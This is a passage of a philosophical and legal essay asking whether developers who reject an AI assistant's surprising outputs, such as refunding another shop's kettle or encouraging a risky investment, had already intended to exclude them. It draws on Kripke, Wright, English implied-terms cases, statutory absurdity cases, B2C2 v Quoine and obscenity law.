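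Heal (1995) quotes a remark of Wittgenstein's, from section 210, that suggests a further check. A teacher may feel that she understands more than she manages to explain, so that her pupil has to guess the essential thing. Wittgenstein answers that she gives the pupil every explanation she can give herself. By that test, the team's intent about A was merely underexpressed, because any member could have added that refunds are for things the shop has sold. But if someone had asked the evening before what "keep customers happy" meant when a customer announces a risky plan, the team would have had no explanation to give and would have had to work one out.

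### Kripke against dispositions

Section 187 might suggest a theory on which what people mean simply is what they are disposed to answer. Saul Kripke attacked that theory in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his argument in detail. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, where

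x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The right answer would then be 5. All your earlier sums fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. He is not asking how you know, since he lets you remember perfectly everything you have ever done and thought.

The puzzle applies to intentions as well as words. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that whether words get their content from thoughts or thoughts from words, which philosophers dispute, the two "must stand or fall together". So if nothing makes it true that you meant plus, nothing makes it true that the shop's team intended one policy rather than another.

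The natural answer is that you were disposed to say 125, as the team was disposed to reject A and B. Kripke's first objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so nobody is disposed to add them. A function that matches addition up to that limit and gives 5 beyond it would fit a person's dispositions equally well. Likewise, "no refund without a purchase" and "no refund without a purchase, unless the conversation is too long for anyone to read" produce the same rejections in every log a person could review. The problem is worse with only one rejection. Rejecting B fits a policy against encouraging risky investments, one against discussing money at all, and one against advising anyone who sounds worried.

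Dispositionalists reply that you *would* give the sum of any two numbers, however long, under ideal conditions. Kripke objects that if those conditions include a much bigger brain and a much longer life, nobody knows what you would say, and you might go mad. If they include being able to carry out your intentions about the numbers, the reply assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. Simon Blackburn has a better reply. Someone could break a glass at endlessly many places and times, and with endlessly many hammers. The glass lasts for only a finite time, as we do, but we still call it fragile. Jared Warren adds that long sums consist of short steps, such as adding two digits and carrying one, and people are disposed to perform each step. This helps with A, since looking for a purchase is a step that the team could apply to any refund, but not with B, for which the team had no procedure.

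Kripke's second objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We want to say that she means plus and keeps making mistakes. But if her dispositions determine what she means, she means some other function and is computing it correctly.

A developer can reject an output by mistake in the same way. Suppose the shop's log viewer lists gift orders on a separate tab, which one developer never opens. She sees the assistant refund a toaster, finds no order under the customer's name, and immediately rejects the refund, saying, "We never meant it to do that." But the customer's sister had bought the toaster from the shop, and the team had always meant to refund gifts. The developer would make the same mistake with every gift. When a colleague opens the tab, she takes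 back what she said. Her rejection was wrong about what she intended, so her intent can't have been simply to rule out whatever she was disposed to reject. If it had been, she would have intended to refuse refunds on gifts and would have had nothing to take back.

Blackburn replies that people are also disposed to check and correct themselves, so we should look at the answer they would settle on. That gives the right result for the toaster. But it is hard to say which corrections count, because a forceful manager might talk the developer out of a sound verdict as easily as a colleague talks her out of a bad one. If we count only the corrections that bring her back to what she intended, we again assume what we set out to explain. Still, a team can often show which corrections are sound by pointing to its other plans and decisions, as this team can with gifts.

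Kripke thought that nearly every objection to dispositionalism comes down to his third, which is that if you meant plus, you *should* answer 125, whereas a disposition only implies that you *would*. In Boghossian's version, if someone means horse by "horse", it is correct for her to apply the word to horses on Alpha Centauri and incorrect to apply it to cows there, whatever she would actually say.

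We can test this by imagining that the team had approved the outputs. If the team already had the relevant intention the evening before, approving them the next morning should have been a mistake, and not merely a surprise. If a developer had approved the refund for the kettle, her colleagues could have shown her that she was departing from the team's own policy. If she had approved the advice about the restaurant, they could have called her careless or unkind, but it is much harder to say which of the team's intentions she would have misapplied.

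Some dispositionalists reject the demand. Paul Horwich holds that we should apply words correctly because we have reason to want true beliefs, and that meaning itself needs no special "should". Hannah Ginsborg tries to meet the demand partway by adding an attitude to the disposition. On her account, people also take each answer to be the appropriate way of going on from what they did before. The team had that attitude when it rejected B and felt sure that the rejection fit everything it had wanted, but a pupil who writes 1004 feels just as sure. Boghossian warns that whether the objection succeeds is a much more complicated question than it first appears.

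The sceptic's argument can't support the formation reading for B alone. If it works, nobody had a determinate intent about A either, or ever meant plus by "plus". Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for a fact about what someone means and say that we are entitled to claim she means plus when her answers agree with ours in enough cases. Boghossian prefers to accept that there are facts about meaning and deny that they reduce to anything else. Kripke admitted that such a view might be irrefutable but called it desperate, because it doesn't explain how a state of a finite mind can settle endlessly many cases.

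### Wright on the authority of "I never meant that"

So far the choice has been between an intent that the developer already had before she reported it and no intent at all. The philosopher Crispin Wright proposes something in between. He starts from how we treat people's statements about their own minds. According to Wright (1998), in *Self-knowledge*, we don't ask for evidence when someone tells us what she intends, and we normally take her word for it, but we may overrule her if believing her would stop us from making sense of what she does.

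This combination is puzzling. If an intention were an event that she observed inside herself, it would either have happened or not, and nothing she did later could count against it. If it were a trait like patience or conceit, other people could be as good at judging it as she is. Wright's solution is that her judgment about what she intends partly determines what she intends.

Hossein Khani, in *Intention, Judgement-Dependence and Self-Deception*, sets out the proposal as a "provisional equation":

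If conditions C hold, then (S intends to φ if and only if S judges that S intends to φ).

Conditions C are that S has the necessary concepts, is attending to the question of what she intends, and isn't deceiving herself about it. A judgment made under these conditions is a "best" judgment. There are two possible explanations of why best judgments match intentions. People may be extremely good at *tracking* facts about their intentions that hold independently of what they think, or their best judgments may *determine* what they intend. Wright argues for the second explanation.

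A lecture handout, *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), uses colour and shape to explain the difference. To tell whether something is red, you look at it attentively in good light, and we can describe those conditions without mentioning whether it is red. To tell whether something is pear-shaped, you have to look at it from several sides, which takes time, and the object must keep its shape while you do. The conditions for judging shape well therefore include facts about shape that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Wright thinks colour and intention can pass the test for being determined by our judgments, but shape cannot.

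For intention to pass the test, people must be able to know the equation just by understanding the concepts in it. Its conditions must not assume any fact about what S intends, and they must not amount to "whatever it takes for S to be right". The condition that S is not self-deceived threatens to amount to that. Wright's solution is that we may presume S is not self-deceived until we have evidence to the contrary. Hossein Khani argues that Wright had no need to worry, because isolated cases of self-deception are local failures that the account was never meant to cover.

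If Wright is right, a developer who says "I never meant that" has authority even if there was no hidden state for her to consult. Her colleagues should believe her because that is how the concept of intention works. She would lose that authority if she had read only the first line of the log, or had not understood what the assistant was being asked. Her earlier conduct could also undermine her claim. If, a week before, she had chosen as a model for the assistant's replies one that congratulated a customer on remortgaging his house to buy a boat, her colleagues could reasonably conclude that she was fooling herself. Annalisa Coliva, whose view Hossein Khani discusses, would be more lenient, because she distinguishes intentions as commitments from mere dispositions, and people can fail to live up to a commitment that they really have.

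A developer's authority about what she meant also depends on how she arrives at her claim. Wright discusses the moment in Jane Austen's *Emma* when Emma learns that her friend Harriet hopes to marry Mr Knightley. Emma is startled by how much she minds, and after a few minutes' thought she realises that she wants him to marry no one but herself. She is interpreting herself, because she has inferred her desire from her reaction. Wright says that in real life such a conclusion could be seriously mistaken, and we could properly ask for her grounds. A developer who reasons "I was so appalled that I must have been against this all along" is in Emma's position. She is applying the argument from on-sight rejection to herself, and anyone who relies on that argument gives up the special authority of simply saying what she meant.

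Another problem is that the equation applies only when conditions C hold, and one of them is that the person is attending to the question. The evening before, nobody on the team was attending to whether the assistant might encourage a risky investment, so the equation doesn't apply to that evening. The *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* handout instead puts the conditions inside the equation: S intends something if and only if, *given conditions C*, S believes that she intends it. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this version would imply that an inattentive person has every possible intention. To avoid that, "given conditions C" has to mean that she *would* believe it if she attended to the question. But then the electro-fink problem returns, because attending to the question may be what gives her the intention.

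A defender of Wright could let the next morning's judgment settle what the team had intended the evening before. Wittgenstein seems willing to allow something similar. In his example, someone in pain who can also hear a neighbour's piano being tuned says "It'll soon stop." Asked which he meant, he says the piano. Wittgenstein asks whether the man is reporting a connection or making one, and replies, "Can't I say both?" The answer is partly a report because it relates to things that didn't simply appear with the words, such as what the man would have said if asked at the time. By that standard, the team reports a good deal when it denies A, including a budget and an earlier correction, but when it denies B it reports little beyond how it would have reacted.

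Two objections are more fundamental. Boghossian argues that the proposal is circular if it is meant to explain mental content in general, because a judgment about what I intend must already have a content before it can determine anything. Mark Johnston objects that we can normally explain why someone believes she intends to travel tomorrow by saying that she does intend to. If Wright is right, this seems to amount to saying that she believes it because she is attentive and believes it, which explains nothing. Johnston's argument assumes that we can swap equivalent statements inside explanations, and a defender of Wright could deny that. But it shows that by relying on Wright, the detection reading would lose an explanation it requires, that the developer says "we never meant that" *because* of an intent she already had.

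### The kettle and the savings

If established practice can settle cases that nobody considered, as Child's reading of Wittgenstein allows, then the team had excluded A. Everyone on the team had long experience of the practice of selling things, recording orders and refunding them, and a refund for another shop's kettle is an easy case within it. B is more like the dice, because the instruction was general, the result was appalling, and everyone accepts the objection. But, as with the coffee plantation, the objection shows only that the team hadn't asked for B, which is weaker than having intended to prevent it.

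Anyone who thinks that rules settle nothing until people apply them will treat both rejections as decisions. On this view, A seems settled beforehand only because everyone decides it the same way. On Kripke's sceptical solution, that agreement is all we can ask for, and it entitles us to withhold the refund and to say that the team meant to refuse it. For B, we can say only that the team rejects such encouragement, since that is all its members agree on.

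A simple dispositionalist has to count both outputs as excluded, because the team was disposed to reject both. This is too generous, as the toaster example shows. A more careful dispositionalist, who also looks at how people plan and what they would take back, will find a settled intent about A but mainly a disposition to form one about B.

On Wright's account, the team can say "we never meant that" about both A and B, and its colleagues should accept this unless they have evidence against it. The team's earlier conduct supports the claim about A, but the claim about B stands only because nothing has contradicted it yet.

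## Legal tests that treat an obvious objection as proof of what was meant

A developer can say "we never meant that" and leave the matter there, but a court has to rule on such a claim because somebody must bear the loss. English contract law has a test for these claims that relies on an immediate reaction, and judges applying statutes often reason similarly about legislators.

### "Oh, of course!"

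In 1933 Southern Foundries hired a Mr Shirlaw as managing director for ten years, a post only a director could hold. New owners later took over the company, gave themselves the power to remove directors, and removed him with years left on his contract. The contract did not cover this, but in *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939) a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the company had broken an *implied term*, which is part of a contract even though nobody wrote it down.

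Lord Justice MacKinnon offered a test for finding implied terms in a contract. A clause was already part of the agreement if both parties would have silenced an officious bystander with a testy "Oh, of course!" when he suggested it during their bargaining.

The testiness matters because people who regard a question as open stop to think about it or ask for something in return. Irritation makes more sense if the answer was already common ground, so MacKinnon could treat this reaction as evidence of an unspoken agreement. This improves on the argument from on-sight rejection because the reaction comes before anything has gone wrong, when neither party knows which answer will cost it money, and because both parties have to share it. But nobody observes the reaction, so the judge has to imagine it, and the bystander's question, like the electro-fink, may create the state it was supposed to reveal.

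The test does exclude some terms. In *Spring v National Amalgamated Stevedores and Dockers Society* (1956), a trade union argued that a member had implicitly accepted an agreement between unions about poaching one another's members. The judge rejected the argument because he thought the member would have said "What's that?" if a bystander had mentioned the agreement.

The bystander's questions can get conflicting answers about output B. Suppose the bystander had been in the room when the shop's team wrote its instruction and had asked, "Shall we add that it mustn't cheer people on when they gamble their savings?" The team would have given a testy "of course". But it would probably also have said "of course" to "Shall we add that it should be warm about customers' plans?", and in output B the assistant was warm about a customer's plan. The two answers can't both show what the team had already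 settled about B. It is harder to construct a conflicting question for output A. The team would have given the same testy "of course" to "Shall we add that it mustn't refund things people bought elsewhere?" If asked "Shall we add that it should be generous with refunds?", it would probably have said "Yes, on our own goods", which is consistent with the first answer.

### Intending what never crossed one's mind

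Kramer (2004), in *Implication in Fact as an Instance of Contractual Interpretation*, defends inferring intention from the reply "of course". People who use the word "bachelor" don't stop to consider whether bachelors have to be human, but if somebody says "My tadpole is a bachelor", they will reply that this is impossible. Linguists use such replies to find out what speakers know about a word even when they can't define it. Kramer thinks the bystander's question works similarly, in that both reactions depend on norms that the speaker neither thought of nor expressed, but which were "nevertheless intended".

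This explains well how a standing intent could produce an instant reaction without earlier conscious thought. But the reply in this example draws on a shared practice that many contracts lack, since everyone who has learned the word "bachelor" has learned to exclude tadpoles. The parent in Wittgenstein's example objects to dice just as quickly, even though the word "game" doesn't exclude them.

Kramer's own theory helps to tell such cases apart. He argues that readers constantly fill out the words of a contract, and that implying a whole new term is the extreme case. People often leave details of an existing term unstated because they seem obvious, but they are less likely to leave out a whole term. Kramer thinks this is why courts apply such strict tests before they imply one. Refusing to refund a kettle bought at another shop is a detail of the refund policy. A duty to be careful about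 customers' private investments would be a new term in a shop's instructions, so we would expect a team that intended it to write it down.

Kramer also distinguishes two reasons why a contract may not cover a case: the parties may have intended nothing about it, which leaves a true gap, or they may have intended something that nobody can identify from their words. His example of the second is *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), a dispute about cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*, when two ships had that name. A bystander's question can't reliably show which reason applies, since people with no prior view may still say "of course" to an attractive suggestion. Todd Rakoff, whom Kramer cites as a critic, regards the courts' talk of intention in this area as a "ceremonial bow" to the idea that people make their own bargains.

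### From the actual parties to reasonable people

Later judges partly admitted this. In *Attorney General of Belize v Belize Telecom* (2009), a company's articles gave the holder of certain shares the power to appoint and remove two directors. The holder then lost some of the shares, and the articles gave nobody a way to remove the directors it had appointed. The Privy Council held that the articles implicitly required those directors to leave office. Lord Hoffmann wrote that there was "only one question", which was what the document, read as a whole against its background, "would reasonably be understood to mean". *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company*, a note by the law firm Fenwick Elliott, quotes the question in full.

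Lord Hoffmann added that it doesn't matter if the actual parties would have said to the bystander, "Could you please explain that again?" Someone drafting a complicated document may not think through everything that could happen, and it may take careful reading to see that only one answer fits the rest of the document. On this view, a term can belong to a contract even if the bystander's question would have baffled the people who signed it. The term doesn't depend on an immediate reaction, and its presence is weak evidence of what anybody had in mind.

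In 2015, the UK Supreme Court partly reversed course in *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company*. Marks and Spencer had paid a full quarter's rent in advance, ended its lease partway through the quarter and asked for the rest back. The court refused to imply a term requiring a refund. It returned to the traditional tests, which allow a term only if the contract needs it to work commercially ("business efficacy") or if it is so obvious that it went without saying. The court treated Lord Hoffmann's remarks as "a characteristically inspired discussion rather than authoritative guidance", a line quoted in Lloyd's Shipping & Trade Law's *The Supreme Court re-frames the modern law of implied terms*. The article *Belize it or not* argues that the decision was a step backwards and that the court was wrong to separate implying terms from interpreting them.

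The bystander test had returned, but Lord Neuberger explained that, strictly speaking, the court asks how reasonable people in the parties' position would have answered the bystander when they made the contract, rather than how the actual parties would have answered. He agreed with an earlier judge that implying a term is "not critically dependent on proof of an actual intention". He also held that it isn't enough that the parties would have agreed to a term if someone had suggested it. He warned that anyone using the test must word the bystander's question with the utmost care, and the question about being warm to customers shows why.

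In English law, a judge who knew for certain that both parties would have agreed to a term if asked would still not have sufficient grounds for implying it. Courts therefore don't credit people with whatever they would have agreed to, and they also hold people to terms they may never have intended. This is a sensible way to allocate losses under a contract, because each side has to rely on what it can reasonably take the other to mean. But a developer who says that something was "so obvious it went without saying" is borrowing a phrase from a test that is no longer about what the speaker had in mind.

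### When the words lead somewhere absurd

Kramer links the business-efficacy test to a presumption that people don't intend absurd results. In *Wickman v Schuler* (1974), Lord Reid said that the more unreasonable a result is, the less likely it is that the parties intended it. This is hard to dispute, but it supports only the weaker meaning of "we never meant that", which is that the parties didn't intend the result. When interpreting statutes, judges have sometimes gone further and treated legislators as having meant to exclude such a result.

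The idea goes back at least to Aristotle's discussion of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (V.10). Laws have to be general, he says, but on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. When a law's general words give the wrong result, a judge should correct them by asking what the lawmaker would have said if present, and would have put into the law if they had known. *Revisiting the Contribution of Literal Meaning to Legal Meaning* (Flanagan 2009) quotes the passage where Aristotle compares such a decision to the leaden rule that builders used on Lesbos, which bends to the shape of the stone. Aristotle calls this a correction, and it doesn't require the lawmaker to have already decided the case. What the lawmaker "would have said" could just as well be a judgment formed on hearing about it.

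*Riggs v Palmer* (1889) is the classic modern example. Elmer Palmer, aged sixteen, poisoned his grandfather, who had left him most of his property but might have changed the will. The will was valid, and New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the state's highest court refused to let Palmer inherit. Judge Robert Earl wrote that the legislators could never have intended such a person to benefit, and that they would undoubtedly have provided for the case if they had thought of it. The second claim is very plausible, but it implies that they had not thought of the case, and it describes only what they would have decided.

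Earl's better argument for prior intent was that courts had long applied the principle that nobody may profit from their own wrong. Legislators who knew this could rely on it without writing it into every statute, much as the shop's team could rely on its refund policy. Judge John Clinton Gray dissented because the legislature had specified exactly how people could make and revoke wills, and he thought the court had no power to add other ways.

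Flanagan argues from cases like *Riggs* that the literal meaning of a statute can never settle the right legal result by itself. For example, a traffic statute mentions neither wind nor earthquakes. Nobody thinks a gentle wind matters to the guilt of a driver who crosses a red light, but an earthquake that pushed the car over the line clearly would. Since the statute mentions neither, its wording can't settle which one matters, and Flanagan offers no theory of what does. A court could therefore be right to excuse the driver in the earthquake even if the legislature had intended nothing about earthquakes.

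*Holy Trinity Church v United States* (1892) shows the risk of imagining what legislators would have said. An 1885 statute banned bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English rector. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute did not apply. Justice David Brewer imagined a member of Congress proposing a bill that openly forbade churches to hire eminent clergymen from abroad, and asked whether it would have received a single vote. But Congress had thought about exceptions, and it exempted actors, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, among others, without exempting ministers.

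Brewer did have written evidence. A Senate committee had reported that it would have preferred the words "manual labor" but expected courts to read the bill that way. Adrian Vermeule later argued that the rest of the legislative record supported the opposite reading. So the legislators' intent was open to dispute on details that are easy to overlook when one imagines a unanimous vote.

John Manning argues against this reasoning in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003). In a passage that Flanagan quotes, he writes that respect for the legislative process "requires judges to adhere to the precise terms of statutory texts". Legislators bargain, and some accept awkward wording to get a bill passed. Even if all of them would recoil from a result, they might not have agreed on an exception or its scope, and the bill might have failed while they argued. Manning would deal with absurd results by reading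 words in context and, in extreme cases, by applying constitutional limits.

Manning's objection is weaker for *Riggs*, where it is hard to imagine anyone holding out for the rights of murderers. It is also weaker for a small team than for a legislature, since a team can meet and agree. But his worry still applies to the team's reaction to B. Although everyone rejected the output, they might not have agreed on what the assistant should say instead, even if they had discussed savings before the launch.

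### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Those judges had to imagine people's reactions, but two Singapore courts had real reactions to consider in a case where computer programs produced an outcome that shocked everybody. The Singapore International Commercial Court decided *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* in 2019, and the Singapore Court of Appeal decided the appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in 2020.

Quoine ran an online cryptocurrency exchange and did most of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and over the next six days the supply of offers to trade ether for bitcoin dwindled. B2C2, another market-maker, used software written almost entirely by its director, Maxime Boonen.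 The software calculated its prices from the orders already on the exchange. To keep it running when there were too few orders, Boonen had given it a fallback, or "deep", price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.

Late on 19 April, the shortage of offers caused Quoine's software to flag two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which eventually was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin, and received roughly 3,093 bitcoin instead of about 12. Quoine's chief technology officer saw the trades the next day and reversed them, although the exchange's terms made a filled order "irreversible". B2C2 sued, and both courts held that Quoine had broken its contract, the appeal court by four to one.

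Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But no person on either side knew about these trades when the programs made them. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the code and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that.

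They found that he wasn't. Boonen had started with "a very high number", lowered it to 50 and then to 10, and had mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He knew the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought a trade at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen.

Quoine wanted the judges to imagine instead that the traders had met on the floor of an exchange, and to ask what they would have known and agreed to there. This is close to the officious bystander test. The majority called the exercise "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. Quoine also proposed an implied term that would let it reverse abnormal trades. In Singapore, a court can imply a term only if the parties did not contemplate the issue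 at all, and here the contract had already addressed reversal with the word "irreversible". A Singapore judge who implies a term therefore also concedes that the parties had formed no intent on the issue.

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that the email showed he knew there had been a mistake. The majority replied that at most it showed his state of mind *after* he learned of the trades, which was outside the relevant period. If anything, they thought, his alarm counted against the idea that he had foreseen such a mistake and designed the software to profit from it. The majority were considering whether he knew of other people's errors, not whether he had intended to exclude such trades, but their point about timing applies equally to a developer who recoils on reading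 a log.

Boonen's reaction was also less immediate than the email suggests. He testified that he was surprised, checked whether either system had an error, found none, and then thought that "something incredible" must have happened in the market overnight.

The majority even described B2C2's prices as "exactly what B2C2 intended them to be", since the software had done what Boonen programmed it to do. The fallback price had applied in circumstances he couldn't foresee, as he meant it to. So an outcome can astonish someone and still fall under a general intention of theirs.

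A co-founder of Pulsar, one of the two customers, testified that the firm had "never contemplated" trades at such prices. The trial judge accepted this and treated it as a mistaken belief about a term of the contracts. The appeal majority agreed that the belief was genuine but described it as an assumption that the exchange wouldn't fail. A team that "never contemplated" output B may likewise have assumed that its assistant would behave sensibly. The team could hold that belief about its assistant without having given it any instruction about savings.

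Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to satisfy, because Boonen would have had to foresee this error or know in advance that every trade at the fallback price must result from some error. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. He thought the answer was obvious, and B2C2's email confirmed it. He doubted that Boonen's theory about the market had lasted "more than a second", since B2C2 was connected to fifteen exchanges and could see that nothing unusual had happened on the others. He wrote that people who use computers have not agreed to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

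But Mance did not claim that the parties had already intended to exclude these trades. He agreed that it was hard to find a mistake about a contract term, and proposed that a court should be able to undo an obvious windfall if nobody else had relied on it. On his approach, immediate recognition of an error is a reason to reverse its effects, whatever anyone had intended. That might be enough for the shop to disown its assistant's advice. The majority worried that traders who commit themselves to programs would no longer know which of their contracts would stand.

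Both courts considered software that always gives the same output for the same input. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The shop's assistant is a harder case for the majority's method because Boonen had at least chosen the number that caused the trouble, while nobody on the team had chosen the words of output B or anything close to them.

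### What readers want a text to mean

A judge who imagines what people would have said may imagine the answer the judge prefers. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes it as a longstanding question whether judges use their interpretive tools sincerely or as "window-dressing for a preferred outcome". Experiments by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani suggest that sincerity would not remove this risk.

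*Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), whose abstract appeared in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Cool Forthcoming Article*, reports a survey in which nearly 1,000 law students read statutes and said whether they were ambiguous. Students with strong views about who should win were much less likely to find any ambiguity. When the researchers asked instead whether ordinary readers would find the text ambiguous, the answers depended much less on the students' own preferences.

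The follow-up, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2011), bears more directly on intent. The researchers surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most in their first semester. Each student read short versions of real Supreme Court cases. In one, a statute gave extra prison time to anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug-trafficking offence, and the defendant had offered to trade his gun for cocaine. Students said which side they thought should win on policy grounds, ignoring the text. They were also told to set that preference aside and say which side's reading of the statute was better. Some judged which reading fitted the ordinary meaning, others which fitted what the drafters had intended, and others which one ordinary readers would choose.

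Students found it very difficult to set their preferences aside. One case asked whether a man who sold a pornographic video had to know that a performer was under 18 to be guilty. Of the students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the ordinary meaning better, compared with 11% of those who strongly favoured the defendant. The gap nearly disappeared, at 37% and 40%, when students were asked what ordinary readers would think.

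Asking about the drafters' intent helped much less than asking about ordinary readers. The researchers scored students' preferences and readings from 1 to 4, with 4 most favourable to the government. In a regression combining all the cases, each one-point difference in a student's preference went with a difference of about 0.48 points in what the student thought the drafters intended. The figure was about 0.53 for ordinary meaning and 0.21 for ordinary readers. Between students who strongly favoured the defendant and those who strongly favoured the government, that amounts to a gap of about 1.4 points for the drafters' intent and 0.6 for ordinary readers.

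The whole model explained about 18% of the variation in the answers, so preferences were far from the only influence. The students had no legislative history to consult, which left them little to rely on except the text and their own sense of what was reasonable. They were not judges, although an earlier round of the research had found no significant difference between students at the start and end of their first year. The students' readings could have shaped their preferences, but Farnsworth and colleagues think this unlikely because the preferences were the same whichever version of the question the students answered.

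Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people easily project their own good sense onto an idealised legislator or judge, but less easily onto an ordinary reader, whom they may imagine as slightly duller than themselves. If so, the move from actual parties to reasonable people in *Marks and Spencer* may not reduce the bias much, because a reasonable person is also idealised. The answers about ordinary readers are not necessarily more accurate either, since, as Farnsworth and colleagues point out, nobody has a set of unbiased ordinary readers to check them against.

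Unlike these students, developers can sometimes remember what they were planning. The team can do so for output A. For B, it has only the instruction to keep customers happy and a strong wish that the assistant had said something else, so it is in roughly the same position as the students guessing at the drafters' intent. The team could show the instruction to people who haven't seen B and ask what an ordinary reader would think it rules out. Their answers would be less partisan, but they would be evidence of what the instruction conveyed, which may differ from what the team intended.

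The bias would also be harder to notice at the shop. Farnsworth and colleagues could detect it because their students disagreed about who should win and interpreted the same words accordingly. Everyone on the team dislikes B. If that dislike shapes what they think they meant, it will bias them all in the same direction, and they will agree that the intent was obvious.

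## Legal standards that are settled case by case

A judge interpreting a contract or statute can at least ask what its makers meant by its words, but in some areas of law the words settle very little. Drivers must take "reasonable" care and states may ban "obscene" films, but nobody could list in advance everything that is careless or obscene. Lawyers call such a test a *standard*. Courts decide much of what a standard requires case by case, whereas a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 70 miles an hour, fixes most of its applications in advance.

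The shop's refund policy works like a rule, but the only thing that might have covered output B was the team's standard that the assistant should treat customers well. So whether the team already intended to exclude B depends partly on how much people settle when they adopt a standard.

### "I know it when I see it"

Ohio convicted Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager, of obscenity for showing *The Lovers*, Louis Malle's French film about an unhappy marriage. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three in *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964). According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)*, no opinion for overturning it had the support of more than two justices.

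Justices Arthur Goldberg and Potter Stewart each added a short opinion. Goldberg wrote that the love scene was too brief for most viewers to notice anything questionable, a reason that anyone who had seen the film could check. Stewart gave no such reason for his conclusion that the film was not "hard-core pornography", which he thought was all the Constitution allowed states to punish. He declined to define the term, and thought that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so", but wrote that he knew it when he saw it.

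Justice Stewart wrote "I know it when I see it" while explaining that *The Lovers* was not hard-core pornography, though people often quote the line as if he were condemning something. It is easier to tell that something falls outside a category than to tell where the category ends. Nobody could have worked out from his verdict on that film alone how he would judge a more explicit one.

Still, Stewart claimed to have a standard before he watched the film, and he may well have had one that he couldn't yet put into words. He cited earlier decisions in which the Court had overturned bans on films and magazines, some with almost no explanation, and inferred from them that only hard-core pornography could still be punished. In his dissent in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966), he described hard-core pornography in words borrowed from a government brief. If that description matched what he meant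 in 1964, he already had the standard then and just hadn't fully expressed it. But adopting the brief's wording may also have settled details that he had left open.

The law professor Paul Gewirtz defended Stewart in *On "I Know It When I See It"* (1996). Gewirtz thought the sentence shocks people only because such language is so unusual in a Supreme Court opinion. He praised Stewart's candour about reaching a verdict without any "conscious process of deduction", and argued that nonrational elements have a proper place in judging. Wright (2006), a legal scholar and not the philosopher Crispin Wright, discusses this defence and cautions against simply assuming that intuitions are nonrational. Oldfather counts Stewart among the judges who believe that law can include ideas nobody can fully put into words. Another was Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1905 that decisions depend on "a judgment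 or intuition more subtle than any articulate major premise".

If they are right, a developer who can't say what is wrong with an output may still be applying a standard she already had, but she may equally be making a new judgment. Words can also convey more than Stewart's remark suggests. UMKC's *Regulation of Obscenity*, a university teaching page, reprints an account of how the justices gathered to watch films from obscenity cases. Justice John Marshall Harlan, whose sight was failing, sat a few feet from the screen and had a clerk or a colleague describe the action.

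Nobody else can predict or check Stewart's verdicts. Jacobellis couldn't have consulted Stewart before booking *The Lovers*, and studying the other justices' votes wouldn't have helped him much. In *Grove Press v. Gerstein* (1964), decided the same day as *Jacobellis*, five U.S. Supreme Court justices overturned a Florida ruling against Henry Miller's novel *Tropic of Cancer* by citing three different opinions from *Jacobellis*. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought the Constitution forbade all such censorship. William Brennan and Goldberg asked how the average person would judge a work by contemporary community standards, and Stewart relied on his own category. Members of a team that unanimously rejects B may likewise be just as divided about why.

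In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a game of "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. Players could try to predict his rulings, but nobody could check one and find it wrong. A cricket scorer's ruling may also be final, but it can be wrong, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule. If "unacceptable" means only whatever the developers reject on sight, they are playing scorer's discretion, and the assistant had no earlier intent to miss. The detection reading requires the developers to be more like cricket scorers, who can be wrong, as one developer was about the toaster.

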